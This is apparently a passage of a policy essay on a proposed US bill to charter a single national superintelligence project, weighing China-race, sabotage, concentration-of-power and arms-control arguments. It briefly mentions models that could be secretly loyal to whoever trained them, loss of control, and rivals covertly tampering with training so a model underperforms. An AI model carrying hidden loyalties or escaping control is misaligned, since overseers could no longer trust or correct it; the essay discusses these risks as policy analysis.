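- It takes the lead as known. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so Washington and Beijing may disagree about who is ahead.
- It ignores whether anyone can control the resulting models, and who would control the project.

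The transition could also be milder than the formula implies. If companies kept training until the project was ready to take over, *d* might be two or three months. But if the best researchers resigned, *s* would stay lower for the whole period.

### How Beijing might respond

China could respond to the bill with a consolidated project of its own. Forethought thinks China might centralize more efficiently than the United States. China might also put more effort into theft or try to slow American work, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

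Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes the strongest version of the China-race argument should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous. In that version, superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and every government knows it. They do not argue that this is true, but if it is, China would have as much reason to fear an American project as America has to fear a Chinese one. China would keep up if its spies could get into the project, and might attack before the project finished if they could not.

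Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, America might hide its progress, or China might believe it had a good chance of winning. A public debate in Congress about beating China to superintelligence would alert Beijing to the stakes and make the project very hard to hide. That leaves the third way, which requires a close race. The project would therefore be safest from attack if it failed to build the large lead its backers had promised.

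Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a rival could escalate against an AI project, beginning with spying. Next, insiders or hackers could quietly tamper with training so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would be more serious, followed by physical strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Building the data centers underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

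Concentration makes such an attack more tempting, because American training stops if the only legal frontier developer loses its main site. With five companies, the other four would carry on after one lost a data center. Six months is a reasonable interruption to test, because it is the shortest repair time one data center's security lead gave Harris and Harris. As the table shows, an interruption that long would put China ahead.

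The sabotage argument has less evidence behind it than its name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues infer what states would do from those states' interests. Their main precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Sabotaging the AI project of a nuclear power that can retaliate is different. The argument also depends partly on superintelligence being able to defeat China's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect such forces even against superintelligence.

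As Harris and Harris argued, a leading private company might provoke the same attack, so only the extra risk of chartering one project counts against the bill. A law whose stated purpose was to give America a lasting advantage would probably increase the danger, but nobody has estimated by how much.

Excluded companies would have trouble using this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the view that America should impose no requirements on AI companies for fear that China will win, calling it "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy". Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence no matter who takes part. A company that warned Congress about sabotage would have to explain why its own plans for superintelligence would not alarm Beijing too.

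### Which democracy the project would protect

Both sides usually say that China must not lead because it is a dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman share the worry that a monopoly on superintelligence could end democracy in the United States, and they add that the secrecy and haste of a race would leave Congress and the courts little chance to prevent it.

Forethought's tentative judgment against centralization also rests mainly on the risk of concentrated power. With no rival developer, fewer people would have the expertise to notice if a model was secretly loyal to the person who trained it. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public. Forethought is very uncertain about its overall verdict and says that anyone very confident that centralizing would be good "shouldn't be".

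Backers could limit the project to initial training and safety tests, an idea that Forethought raises. The project would have to share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would partly address the companies' complaint about lost competition. But a market that depends on permission is easier to abolish than one in which rivals can build their own models. Forethought also has not seen a plan that it thinks would reliably restrain a project once it became powerful.

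### What would decide the fight

The argument would be most effective against the bill if Google were outside the project. According to Epoch AI, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A project that left it out would go without the largest available stock of chips, and Google could fairly say that the law was leaving some of America's best resources for competing with China unused.

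If the project included all five frontier developers and excluded only startups, the warning about China would be weaker, because startups without frontier models contribute less to the American lead. The startups' investors could still pay to repeat the warning, but the donors behind the super PAC Leading the Future might disagree about this bill. It would exclude startups backed by one donor, Andreessen Horowitz, but could make OpenAI, whose president is another donor, the project's main contractor. Leading the Future also reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin, so it might have less to spend than its early reputation suggested.

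Free-market critics would oppose the bill no matter who was included in the project. Adam Thierer writes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership.

Companies that expected to join an exclusive project on good terms could change sides. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the contributors to the consortium for the Genesis Mission, a government effort. But the mission lets them keep their own models and customers, so their contributions do not show that they would accept a merger, even one that offered them shares, as Comsat offered the telephone carriers.

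Compensating shareholders would not stop researchers from leaving. Forethought suggests that some who are reluctant to work for the American government alone might join an allied project, so fewer might leave. The project's backers could therefore strengthen their argument about China by sharing control with other democracies, though negotiating with them would lengthen the transition.

Whether the argument helped or hurt the bill would depend largely on which Chinese threat worried officials. If they feared losing foreign customers, it would count against the bill, because a secretive project would be bad at selling American AI. If they feared theft, it would favor the bill unless they thought they could guard several companies. Evidence that China had a crash program to build superintelligence would help the bill's backers most, as long as officials did not also expect China to sabotage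 an American program.

Officials also have less drastic ways to control frontier AI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that can do this without buying or merging companies has less need for an exclusive project. The bill would become more attractive if these controls visibly failed, for instance if a stolen American model turned up in a Chinese laboratory.

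The purpose of the project matters as much as its membership. Backers who want speed have to show that pooling gains more than the transition loses, while those who want restraint can accept a smaller lead. A single organization 5.6 months ahead can decide to spend those months on safety, whereas five competitors eight months ahead may each refuse to stop first. This is the best argument for a monopoly under Amodei's rule that America should slow down by no more than its lead. But Forethought warns that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to pause when a pause was most needed.

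The companies could answer that they can coordinate without merging. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Amodei had asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. A narrow exemption from antitrust law would be a much smaller step than a national monopoly, but it would not bind a company that preferred to keep racing.

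Restraint that lasted longer than the American lead would need China's cooperation. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their numerical example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the other country will hold back, then holding back is the better choice when

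10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means whenever *q* is above one in nine. On those numbers even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

The result depends on the assumption that winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman defend this assumption by pointing to war, loss of control and the danger to democracy at home. Someone who thinks America could win safely might value winning alone at 20 instead of 2, and would then want to race whatever China did. Supporters of the bill would disagree in the same way, since some would want the project in order to win and others in order to stop.

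Those who wanted to stop could use exclusivity to make an agreement easier to check, because Chinese inspectors would have one legal American developer to watch instead of five. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was following the rules.
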